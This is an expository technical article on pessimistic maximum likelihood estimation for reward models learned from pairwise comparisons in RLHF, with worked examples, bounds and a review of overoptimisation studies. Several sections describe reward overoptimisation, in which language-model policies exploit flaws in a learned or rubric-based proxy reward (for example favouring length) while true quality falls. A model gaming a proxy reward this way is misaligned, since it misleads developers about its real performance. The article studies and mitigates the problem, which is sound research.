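# Pessimistic maximum likelihood estimation against reward overoptimisation in preference bandits

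## Learning rewards from comparisons and the problem of overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use these judgements to fit a function that gives every output a numerical score, called its reward, and then train the model to produce outputs with high scores. Because the function is only an estimate, an output that appears in few of the judgements can get a high score by chance, and training will then teach the model to produce it. Pessimistic maximum likelihood estimation is meant to prevent this. It estimates how uncertain each reward is, subtracts an amount that grows with the uncertainty, and optimises the result.

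### Prompts and responses as a bandit

Most of the theory simplifies language-model training to a bandit, a choice problem with a single step. The learner picks one option (also called an "arm") and receives a reward, and the episode ends. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees a context, and the best option may depend on it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the prompt as the context and each possible response as an option. A policy is then a rule that picks a response for every prompt, or that gives each response a probability. This simplification treats a whole response as one choice and ignores that the model writes it piece by piece.

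The data make this a preference bandit. Nobody records how good a response is on a scale. Each record holds a prompt, two responses, and the annotator's verdict on which is better. To get from verdicts to rewards one has to assume something about how people choose, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(a) is the reward of response a, then

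P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If two responses have equal rewards, annotators choose each with probability 0.5. If their rewards differ by 1, annotators choose the better response with probability 0.73, so in a hundred judgements of such a pair they would choose the worse one about 27 times. If the rewards differ by 3, they choose the better response 95% of the time.

Fitting the reward means looking for the function r that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. Write n(a≻b) for the number of times annotators preferred a to b. The cross-entropy loss is

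L(r) = − Σ n(a≻b) · log [ 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) ],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Every comparison adds the negative logarithm of the probability that r gave to the verdict that actually occurred: 0.31 if that probability was 0.73, and 1.31 if it was 0.27. The r with the smallest total is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), written r̂ below. With only two options the answer comes out by hand, as r̂(a) − r̂(b) = log(n(a≻b)/n(b≻a)), so 73 wins in 100 give an estimated gap of very nearly 1. Large reward models have no such formula, but developers train them on the same loss.

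Rewards enter the Bradley-Terry formula only through the difference r(b) − r(a). Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level. A convention is needed to make the solution unique. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), for instance, set the reward of one option to 0 in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. The choice of level does not affect which option is best, but it complicates measuring the uncertainty in a single option's reward, so the pessimistic method has to measure options against a reference vector.

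### Policies and what they lose

Given r̂, the simplest thing to do is to choose, for every prompt, the response with the highest estimated reward. This is the greedy policy. Language-model developers usually stop short of it and add a cost for moving away from the policy they started with, π₀. They maximise

E[r̂(a)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the expectation is over responses drawn from the new policy π, and KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

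π_β(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r̂(a)/β) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r̂(a) and put the result back into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β). Only the second term depends on π, and it costs nothing exactly when π equals π_β.

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their estimated rewards differ by 1. The response with the higher estimate ends up with probability 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.99995 when β = 0.1. As β shrinks to zero the policy becomes greedy, and theorists often analyse that limit because it is easier. The formula doesn't account for the number of comparisons behind r̂(a), so two responses with the same estimate and starting probability end up equally likely, even if annotators compared one of them a thousand times and the other once.

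What counts in the end is the true reward, r*. The suboptimality of a policy π̂ is

E[ r*(s, π*(s)) − r*(s, π̂(s)) ],

the average over prompts s of the gap between the best response, π*(s), and the response that π̂ picks. If the best response is always worth 1 and the policy picks one worth 0 on a tenth of prompts, the suboptimality is 0.1. On this measure an estimate can be wildly wrong about a response that no sensible policy would pick, at no cost at all, while one inflated estimate at the top of the list can be expensive.

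An inflated estimate matters more when the learner cannot check it. In online learning, the learner tries the overrated option, gets worse results than estimated, and lowers the estimate. Here the learner has only a dataset of comparisons collected beforehand, so it cannot request another comparison when an estimate is uncertain. Developers can collect new comparisons between rounds of training, but the dataset is fixed within each round.

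### Measuring overoptimisation

Checking whether a policy is actually getting worse requires the true reward, which is unknown when the labels come from human annotators. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

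The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(c₁ − c₂ d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(c₁ − c₂ log d)

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are fitted separately for each method. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, but the best-of-n form, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data were more robust to optimisation, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size hardly beat chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score attainable at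 a given distance, though Gao and colleagues thought this finding might be sensitive to their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold reward mainly to the policy drifting towards responses unlike those in the training pairs. If longer answers were always better in the data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Label noise did not cause the fall in the main experiments, because the gold model's labels contained none. Gao and colleagues also show that if a proxy were just the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, optimising it would still raise the gold reward, only more slowly than the proxy reward. Zhu and colleagues cite these curves as an observed failure of maximum likelihood, but the match is loose. The experiment is good evidence that a learned reward is unreliable where comparisons are thin, but it provides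 little evidence about the effect of noisy labels. A gold model also doesn't capture the difference between what annotators choose and what people actually want.

Later work has found a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. According to a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such methods degrade in a similar way at high KL divergence, sometimes before one full pass through the training data.

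In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much more comparisons help. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly linearly with the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% while M grows five-hundredfold. The fitted line has an intercept, so the reward gain itself need not grow by 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as its square root. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fits much worse. The trend also held when they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 verdicts.

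They also prove a ceiling. In a model where the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL budget K can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The bound holds however one uses the comparisons, so in that model pessimism cannot beat it either. Independence is a harsh assumption, since it makes a comparison uninformative about every response outside the pair, whereas a real reward model generalises. The practical advice of Aouad and colleagues is to let the KL budget grow with log M and no faster. Their measured peaks are also kinder than real life, because they located each peak by looking at the gold score, and a developer without one may stop well past it.

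Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the size of the fall in a recent training run in *Rubric Dropout*, though for a different sort of proxy, a language model that grades answers against a written list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and had a stronger model grade its answers to a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions the drop was much larger, from 67.5% to about 46%. This reward was not learned from comparisons, so pessimistic MLE does not apply to it directly, but the curve has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues drew four years earlier.

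### Pessimism before 2023

The remedy comes from offline reinforcement learning, which deals with datasets that record numerical rewards and that the learner cannot extend. By 2020 several groups had built algorithms that marked down poorly covered actions, conservative Q-learning among them, and these worked well in experiments. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explained why they should. Their argument covers decisions over many steps, but it already bites in a plain bandit. Let a* be the best option and â the one with the highest estimate. Then the loss from choosing â splits into three brackets:

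r*(a*) − r*(â) = [r*(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r*(â)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because â has the highest estimate. The first bracket is the amount by which the best option's estimated reward falls below its true reward, and no algorithm can entirely eliminate this kind of error. The last bracket is the amount by which the chosen option's estimated reward exceeds its true reward. Jin and colleagues call this last part spurious correlation. The same data are used to estimate the rewards and to choose an option, so the chosen option tends to be one whose reward was overestimated.

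Suppose we know a margin Γ(a) for each option such that r̂(a) lies within Γ(a) of the true reward, and we rank the options by r̂(a) − Γ(a) instead. With these lowered values in place of r̂, the last bracket is at most zero and the first is at most 2Γ(a*), so the whole loss is at most 2Γ(a*). This bound doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimates are for the bad options. Online algorithms add the same kind of margin as a bonus for trying uncertain options, while the offline method subtracts it.

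Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, worked out what this requires of the data. Earlier theory often required a dataset to cover every option. Theirs needs only a number C*, which in a plain bandit is 1 divided by the share of records that contain the best option. With N records, the lower-confidence-bound rule has a suboptimality of order √(C*/N), leaving out logarithmic factors. If the best option makes up a tenth of 1,000 records, that is about 0.1, up to a constant. When more than half the records contain the best option, picking the most frequent option does better, with an error that shrinks exponentially in N. The pessimistic rule cannot be optimal both there and elsewhere without advance knowledge of which case applies. In contextual bandits with at least two contexts, however, they prove the rule optimal for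 every value of C*, again up to logarithmic factors.

Two of those authors, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, applied the idea to comparisons in the 2023 paper with Michael Jordan. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, such as the activations of a pre-trained language model just before its last layer. They estimate the weights by maximum likelihood and choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. Counting records per option is no longer enough, because each comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses. Annotators may have judged a response thousands of times without establishing how it ranks against its strongest competitors, if none of those comparisons links it to them, directly or through other responses.

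## How plain maximum likelihood comes to prefer a rarely compared option

Maximum likelihood can fail with only three options. Zhu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which options 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

### One lucky win

By the Bradley-Terry formula, option 3 wins its only comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If it wins, the verdict adds log(1 + exp(−g)) to the loss, where g = r(3) − r(1). This term is 0.69 at g = 0, 0.31 at g = 1, 0.0067 at g = 5 and 0.00005 at g = 10. The loss keeps falling as g grows, and no other comparison involves option 3, so the maximum likelihood estimate puts option 3 infinitely far above option 1. The other thousand verdicts give an estimate of the gap between options 1 and 2 that is usually within 0.14 of the truth. The greedy policy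 picks option 3 and has a suboptimality of 1.

Gradient descent stops at a finite gap that depends on how long training runs, but the greedy choice is wrong as soon as the estimate for option 3 exceeds the estimate for option 1. Limiting the size of the rewards would keep the estimates finite but still leave option 3 with the highest one.

If option 1 wins the comparison instead, the estimate for option 3 goes to minus infinity. This estimate is just as bad, but the greedy policy picks option 1 and has zero suboptimality. The average suboptimality is about 0.27, all of it from the case where option 3 is overestimated.

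The runaway estimate also worsens the reward model's predictions, which Zhu and colleagues call reward overfitting. In fresh comparisons of options 1 and 3, annotators would prefer option 1 73% of the time. A model with g = 10 assigns that preference a probability of 0.00005, so its average loss on such comparisons is about 7.3, compared with 0.58 under the true rewards. Moving g from 5 to 10 reduces the training loss by less than 0.01 but roughly doubles the loss on fresh comparisons of this pair. Zhu and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why, in practice, a reward model's loss on held-out data can start to rise after one pass through the training data.

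Their general result lets chance decide how often each pair appears. Each of the n records compares options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and options 1 and 2 otherwise. The probability that options 1 and 3 meet exactly once is

n · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is above 0.36 for every n and approaches 1/e. Option 3 then wins with probability above 0.26. Multiplying the two gives 0.0936, so with probability at least 0.09 the estimate for option 3 is infinite, the loss on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by as much as one likes, and the greedy policy has a suboptimality of 1.

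The figure of 0.09 is an underestimate, because option 3 can also appear two or three times and win more than half of its comparisons. Adding those cases brings the probability of a wrong choice to about 0.12. In another 37% of datasets, option 3 doesn't appear at all, so its reward is undetermined and the greedy choice depends on the fitting procedure's starting value.

### Maximising over many estimates

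With more options, the failure becomes close to certain. Suppose annotators compare each of ten inferior options once against the best one, and the true gap is again 1. The chance that none of them wins is 0.73¹⁰, or about 0.04, so at least one wins with probability about 0.96. On average 2.7 of the ten win, and maximum likelihood gives each of those an infinite estimate. With a larger true gap, the failure is still likely if there are enough options. An option that trails by 3 wins a single comparison less than 5% of the time, but with a hundred such options the chance that at least one beats the best option is 0.99.

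Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest illustration, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The highest would average 1.54 with ten alternatives and 2.51 with a hundred.

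*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect, in a setting where a system proposes several changes to itself and keeps the one that scores best. When the scores come from fresh data, the winner's score overstates its true value by an average of

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the average maximum of that many standard normal draws. In Smith and Winkler's illustration h² is 0, σ is 1 and κ is 0.85, which gives 0.85 again. If half the variance reflected real differences, the overstatement would be half as large.

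This formula treats all the candidates as equally noisy. In that case the curse causes disappointment more than bad choices, because the highest score still belongs to the candidate most likely to be the best. The problem is worse with preference data because the noise is so uneven. Suppose one option is worth 1 and its value is known almost exactly, while ten others are worth 0 and their estimates have a standard error of 2. At least one of the ten estimates will be above 1 in 97% of datasets, and the highest of them averages about 3.1. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would make the forecast more realistic but would not change the choice. Changing the choice requires subtracting more from the uncertain options, as pessimistic MLE does.

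### Why consistency does not rule this out

Maximum likelihood estimation is consistent, a theorem that Zhu and colleagues restate in the same paper. If the reward of the last option is fixed at 0 and each pair appears in the data with a fixed probability μ(a, a′), the estimated rewards converge in probability to the true ones as n grows. The greedy policy's suboptimality therefore also goes to zero. This seems to contradict a failure probability of 0.09 that holds however large n is.

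The two results differ in whether μ stays fixed as the dataset grows. Suppose options 1 and 3 make up a fixed thousandth of the comparisons. At n = 1,000 the data contain about one comparison of the pair. At n = 10,000 they contain about ten, and the chance that option 3 wins more than half of ten is about 3%. At n = 100,000 they contain about a hundred, and that chance is below one in a million. In the bad case, however, the share is 1/n, so the expected number of comparisons of the pair is always one. A large enough dataset therefore solves the problem for any fixed share, but no single dataset size is large enough for every share.

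Which of these better describes real data depends on how developers collect more of it. The consistency theorem would apply if annotators judged the same pairs of responses again, but developers usually add new prompts and new responses. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a typical language-model dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N prompt-response pairs, far too few to estimate a separate reward for each pair consistently. Each response then appears in about one comparison, and doubling the dataset doubles the number of responses without adding any evidence about the old ones. Zhu and colleagues say that their example imitates problems with about as many unknowns as samples, which is the same regime.

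If the three-option analysis applied directly to such a dataset, maximum likelihood would rate every winner infinitely better than the response it beat, and the dataset would be useless. Reward models avoid this by estimating the effects of features that many responses share. This helps a good deal, but the same problem remains for rare features.

### When options share features

The 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues gives a four-option example of this. The reward is a weighted sum of three features, and the true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The third feature is 0 for every option, and its weight is included only to make the weights sum to zero, as the paper requires. The weight vector must also have length at most 2, which keeps every estimate finite.

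Suppose the first feature marks padded responses and the second marks responses that include a worked example. Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 records, and a₂ with a₃ in one. The last column gives the approximate estimates for large n if a₂ wins its one comparison with a₃.

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Estimate after an unlucky verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (padding and example) | [1, 1, 0] | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
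| a₂ (padding only) | [1, 0, 0] | −1 | n | 1.36 |
| a₃ (neither) | [0, 0, 0] | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ (example only) | [0, 1, 0] | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about padding, because a₁ and a₂ are both padded. The annotator prefers the padded response with probability 0.27. If so, maximum likelihood makes the weight on padding as large as the length limit allows, about 1.36, although the true weight is −1. The greedy policy then picks a₁, which has suboptimality 1, or a₂, which has suboptimality 1.1, if the estimated weight on examples is negative.

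Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof multiplies 0.26 by 0.5, a conservative probability that the verdicts on a₁ and a₂ split roughly as expected, and by a loss of 1, which gives 0.13. They justify the 0.5 only for n above 500, but a direct calculation covers smaller datasets too. After an unlucky verdict, the length limit can keep the weight on padding from being positive only if a₁ and a₂ are compared at least six times and a₁ wins more than four-fifths of those comparisons. The chance of this is at most 2.1%. The expected suboptimality is therefore above 0.26 for every n above 1, well over the 0.1 that the theorem requires.

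The best option, a₄, never appears in a comparison. But a₄ differs from a₃ exactly as a₁ differs from a₂, by the addition of an example, and with n = 1,000 the annotators have judged that difference 999 times. The advantage of a₄ over a₃ can therefore be estimated with a standard error of about 0.06. Option a₁ appears in 999 comparisons, but its advantage over a₄ depends on the effect of padding, which the annotators have judged only once. The paper's measure of coverage is lower when there is better evidence about an option's features. It is about 1 for a₄ whatever the size of the dataset, and about √n for a₁, or 32 at n = 1,000. When options share features, then, how often an option is compared doesn't determine how well it is covered. A penalty based on how often each option appears would count against a₄ and leave a₁ ranked first.

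All of this assumes the reward is a weighted sum of the features. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where that assumption fails. A straight line fits the past data accurately, and neither random assignment of treatments nor splitting the sample reveals the problem. Yet the treatment chosen using the line has a true benefit of zero, because choosing it moves the decision to a range where the line no longer describes the outcomes. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that bias may contribute to overoptimisation alongside the sampling noise they analyse.

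### What to check in a real dataset

The easiest things to count are each option's comparisons and wins. If the model fits a separate, unbounded reward to each option, an option that has won all of its comparisons gets an estimate of positive infinity, and one that has lost them all gets negative infinity. This always happens to an option compared only once. The undefeated options deserve attention first because a greedy policy will pick them.

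The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for every option and a line between any two that annotators have compared. If the graph splits into separate pieces, the data do not determine the level of the rewards in each piece, so they cannot rank options in different pieces. A better algorithm cannot make up for these missing comparisons. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024), which studies rewards with shared features, proves that for some patterns of compared pairs no algorithm can bring the suboptimality to zero. For example, if the comparison of a₂ with a₃ were deleted from the four-option dataset, whether a₁ beats a₄ would depend entirely on a weight that no comparison measures.

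A finite fit requires a connected graph, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that connectedness is not sufficient. In the three-option dataset, lines join option 2 to option 1 and option 1 to option 3, yet the estimate is infinite. L. R. Ford Jr. proved the full condition in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains it using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the option it beat. A finite and unique estimate exists exactly when every option can be reached from every other by following the arrows. After its lucky win, option 3 has an arrow to option 1 but none coming in, so the condition fails. Connectedness can be checked before any verdicts are collected, but Ford's condition depends on the verdicts themselves. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates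 in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to use such a graph to analyse a dataset even when some of the estimates do not exist.

A dataset can pass Ford's test and still give a misleading estimate. If option 3 meets option 1 three times and wins twice, its estimate is finite but sits log 2, or 0.69, above that of option 1. The chance that option 3 wins at least two of three comparisons is 18%, not much lower than its 27% chance of winning a single comparison, so the number of comparisons matters even when the dataset passes the test.

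Both graph tests are almost certain to fail on language-model data, because the two responses to a prompt are usually linked only to each other. It is then more useful to count the comparisons between responses that differ in a given feature. The four-option dataset has one such comparison for padding.

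## Fitting the reward within a bounded family

Pessimistic MLE first fits a reward by ordinary maximum likelihood, but searches only among rewards of limited size. Developers usually set no limit. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the common form of the Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response an unbounded score.

An unbounded fit gives an undefeated option an infinite reward estimate, which no finite penalty can correct. Stopping training early keeps the estimate finite, but under gradient descent the option's lead grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the lead, so with enough steps the lead will exceed any fixed penalty.

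### The three-option data under a bound

This example uses the earlier three-option dataset, in the case where option 3 won its only comparison. The reward r(1) is fixed at 0, and r(2) and r(3) can each take any value between −2 and 2. On this scale, options 2 and 3 both have a true reward of −1.

The thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 put the estimate for option 2 near −1, well inside the limits, so the bound has no effect on it. The estimate for option 3 rises until it reaches the upper limit, +2.

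That estimate is still too high by 3, and the greedy policy still picks option 3, but a penalty can now correct the choice. Option 1 has a reward of 0 by convention and needs no penalty, so subtracting more than 2 from option 3's estimated reward puts it below option 1. The reward model's predictions are also less extreme. Its average loss on fresh comparisons of options 1 and 3 is 1.59, compared with 7.3 when the estimated gap is 10.

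In the 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues write their weighted sum of features as r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where the feature vector φ(s, a) has length at most L. The candidate parameters are

Θ_B = { θ : the entries of θ sum to 0, and ‖θ‖ ≤ B }.

The first condition fixes the overall level of the rewards when each option has its own parameter. The second limits every reward to between −LB and LB. If each of the three options gets its own feature, so that L = 1, and B is 2, the estimates are about −0.26, −1.26 and 1.53. Option 3 now leads option 1 by 1.79 rather than 2, because the limit applies to the three rewards jointly. A value of B is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention it follows.

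### Curvature and the constant γ

The bound is also needed for measuring uncertainty, because comparisons give precise information about a reward gap only when the weaker option wins fairly often. Suppose one option wins all 100 comparisons against another. This would happen with probability 0.51 if the true gap were 5 and 0.78 if it were 6, so the record hardly distinguishes the two. Gaps of 0 and 1 are much easier to tell apart, because the first option would win about 50 comparisons if the gap were 0 and 73 if it were 1.

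The curvature of the loss expresses this as a number. For a pair with reward gap g and win probability p, the second derivative of the loss from one comparison is

p(1 − p) = 1 / (2 + exp(−g) + exp(g)).

It is 0.25 when the options are equal and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. A sharply curved loss rises quickly as the estimate moves away from its minimum, while a flat one leaves many values almost equally plausible. Within a bounded family the curvature cannot fall below its value at the largest gap x that the family allows between compared options:

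γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−x) + exp(x)).

Without a bound, x is infinite and γ is zero.

| Largest gap x | LB, if x = 2LB | Most lopsided win probability | 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 57 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.998 | 405 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.9997 | 2,983 |

The proof by Zhu and colleagues turns this curvature into a limit on the estimation error. Write Δ for the estimated parameter minus the true one, and measure its size ‖Δ‖ by the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. The estimate minimises the loss over the family, and the true parameter belongs to the family, so the loss at the estimate is no higher than the loss at the truth. Along the line between them, though, the curvature adds at least γ‖Δ‖² to the loss, up to a factor of 2. The slope of the loss at the truth has to offset that addition. With unlimited data this slope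 would be zero, and with finite data it differs from zero only by chance. If s is its size in a matching measure, then

γ‖Δ‖² ≤ s‖Δ‖, and so ‖Δ‖ ≤ s/γ.

The factor 1/γ carries over to the confidence interval in the next step. The argument works only if the line segment between the estimate and the true reward lies inside the family, because the curvature could drop below γ outside it.

Zhu and colleagues print x = LB in the statement of their Lemma 3.1 but derive x = 2LB in the proof. The proof is right, because each reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. Their later theorems on rankings split into pairs and on nonlinear rewards also use the doubled value. The printed formula understates 1/γ by more as the range grows, giving 5.1 instead of 9.5 at LB = 1 and 22 instead of 405 at LB = 3.

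A smaller x can sometimes be justified. If every option has its own feature, the difference between two feature vectors has length √2, so no reward gap can exceed √2·B. With B = 2, this lowers 1/γ from 57 to 19. For rankings of several responses fitted jointly, Zhu and colleagues use γ = exp(−4LB), which makes 1/γ about 55 even at LB = 1. Splitting each ranking into pairs restores the pairwise constant.

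### Choosing the bound

If the bound is too small, the family excludes the true reward, and the confidence set cannot contain it however many comparisons there are. If the limit in the three-option example were 0.5, the estimate for option 2 would stop at −0.5, and the model would predict that option 1 beats it 62% of the time. Annotators prefer option 1 in about 73% of a thousand comparisons, so the total loss on those comparisons would be about 26 higher than at −1, far more than chance would explain.

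If the fitted reward of an option with many comparisons is at the bound, the bound is probably too tight. The same result for an option with only one comparison, such as option 3, isn't evidence of this, because its fitted reward would go to the edge of any bounded family.

A tight bound can also erase the order of the best responses. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 5 and 6, and annotators compared each one many times with a response whose reward is 0 but never compared the two with each other. Under a bound of 2, both estimates end up at 2.

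Too large a bound widens every interval, and the width grows exponentially with the bound. Raising the limit on the three-option data from 2 to 6 multiplies 1/γ by about 43. The interval for option 2 widens by the same factor, even though a thousand comparisons measure its reward well, because the formula uses a curvature of 0.0025 throughout instead of the 0.197 at the actual gap of 1. The estimate for option 3 also rises from 2 to 6, so a larger penalty is needed to bring it below option 1.

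Held-out data help little in choosing the limit. A held-out set of 1,000 comparisons with the same proportions would include about one between options 1 and 3, and the predictions for options 1 and 2 are the same whether the limit is 2 or 6.

The bound is easier to think about in terms of how often annotators would choose the worse response in the clearest pair, because γ equals p(1 − p) at the most lopsided win probability p. If they would do so 2% of the time, x is 3.9 and 1/γ is 51. At 0.1%, x is 6.9 and 1/γ is about 1,000. The developer could estimate this rate roughly from repeated judgements of a few easy pairs, preferably using data outside the main fit, because the lemma treats B as fixed in advance.

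A modest bound on the reward is unrealistic for some tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the example of questions with a unique correct answer, where nearly every annotator prefers the correct response. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a win probability that close to 1 only with a very large reward gap between the correct and incorrect responses.

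### Imposing the bound

The theory assumes a constrained fit, which minimises the loss over Θ_B itself. For linear rewards this is a convex problem, and gradient descent solves it if each step also subtracts the mean from the entries of θ and, when the resulting vector is longer than B, shrinks it to length B. Separate limits on each reward, as in the three-option example, work just as well, because the curvature argument needs only a convex family that contains the true reward and keeps the compared gaps below x. Zhu and colleagues note that the fit can also be approximate, since a loss within ε of its minimum adds only a term in ε to the error bound.

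Clipping means fitting without a limit and then cutting the estimates back to the allowed range. On the three-option data it gives the same answer as the constraint, apart from any difference caused by stopping the run early. With a fourth option, clipping can give a much worse estimate. Suppose annotators also compared option 4 with option 3 a thousand times and preferred option 3 in 73% of cases. A long unbounded run might put option 3 at 9 and option 4 at 8. Clipping at 2 makes them equal and loses the preference for option 3, while the constrained fit puts them at 2 and 1 and keeps the gap. The clipped estimate also has a total loss about 110 above that of the true rewards, which breaks the first step of the proof, that the estimate fits at least as well as the truth.

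Quadratic regularisation adds (μ/2)·Σr(a)² to the loss, which is equivalent to placing a normal prior with variance 1/μ on each reward. With option 1 still at 0, the estimate for option 3 becomes 0.40 at μ = 1, 1.63 at μ = 0.1 and 3.36 at μ = 0.01. The estimate for option 2 moves by less than 0.01 in all three cases, because a thousand comparisons outweigh the prior.

This is a convenient way to get finite estimates, but choosing μ does not give the B that the theory requires. One can apply the penalty to θ instead, choose B separately, and check that the fitted θ has length at most B. If both the fitted θ and the true parameter have length at most B, the fitted loss exceeds the loss at the true parameter by at most μB²/2. This excess is small when n is large, and the allowance for an inexact fit covers it. If the fitted θ is longer than B, the guarantee does not apply, and the remedy is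 to use the constrained fit.

With a neural network, the simplest method is a saturating output layer such as r = b·tanh(f/b), where f is the network's raw score. This keeps every reward between −b and b. If each option has its own f, the layer allows the same rewards as limiting each one separately to ±b, except for the endpoints themselves. The estimate for option 3 therefore approaches b as its raw score grows without bound.

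When options share features, the layer makes the reward a nonlinear function of the parameters, and the loss may no longer be convex. Zhu and colleagues have a theorem for this case. It requires limits on the size of the reward (α₀), on its gradient with respect to θ (α₁) and on its second derivative (α₂), and it uses x = 2α₀. But the error bound contains a term

√( (α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)·B² )

that does not shrink as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it.

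The term can be large enough to make the theorem useless. For a single tanh layer with b = 2 on top of linear features with L = 1 and B = 10, the second derivative can reach 0.385 and 1/γ is 57. The term is then about 51 if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. Two parameters in this family can differ by at most 40 in the same measure, apart from a small regularisation term, so the theorem rules out no parameters in the family, even with unlimited data. A saturating layer is a sensible safeguard against runaway scores, but it does not give a neural reward model the linear guarantee.

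### Reducing the exponential cost

The exponential factor arises partly from which responses were compared. In the earlier example, annotators compared the responses worth 5 and 6 only with a response worth 0. They win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart takes many judgements. By the large-sample variance formula, one direct comparison between them estimates the difference in their rewards as precisely as about 109 comparisons of each with the weak response.

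Chen and colleagues base an online algorithm, SE-POPO, on this observation. It runs in about R_max stages, where R_max is the width of the reward range. In each stage, annotators compare responses from a fixed opponent policy with those from a policy in training, and the algorithm favours policies that might have a high win rate. The trained policy becomes the next opponent. While the opponent is much worse than the best policy, a policy that consistently beats it is better by at least a constant amount. Once a response's reward exceeds that of the opponent's response by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability, so the exponential factor no longer appears.

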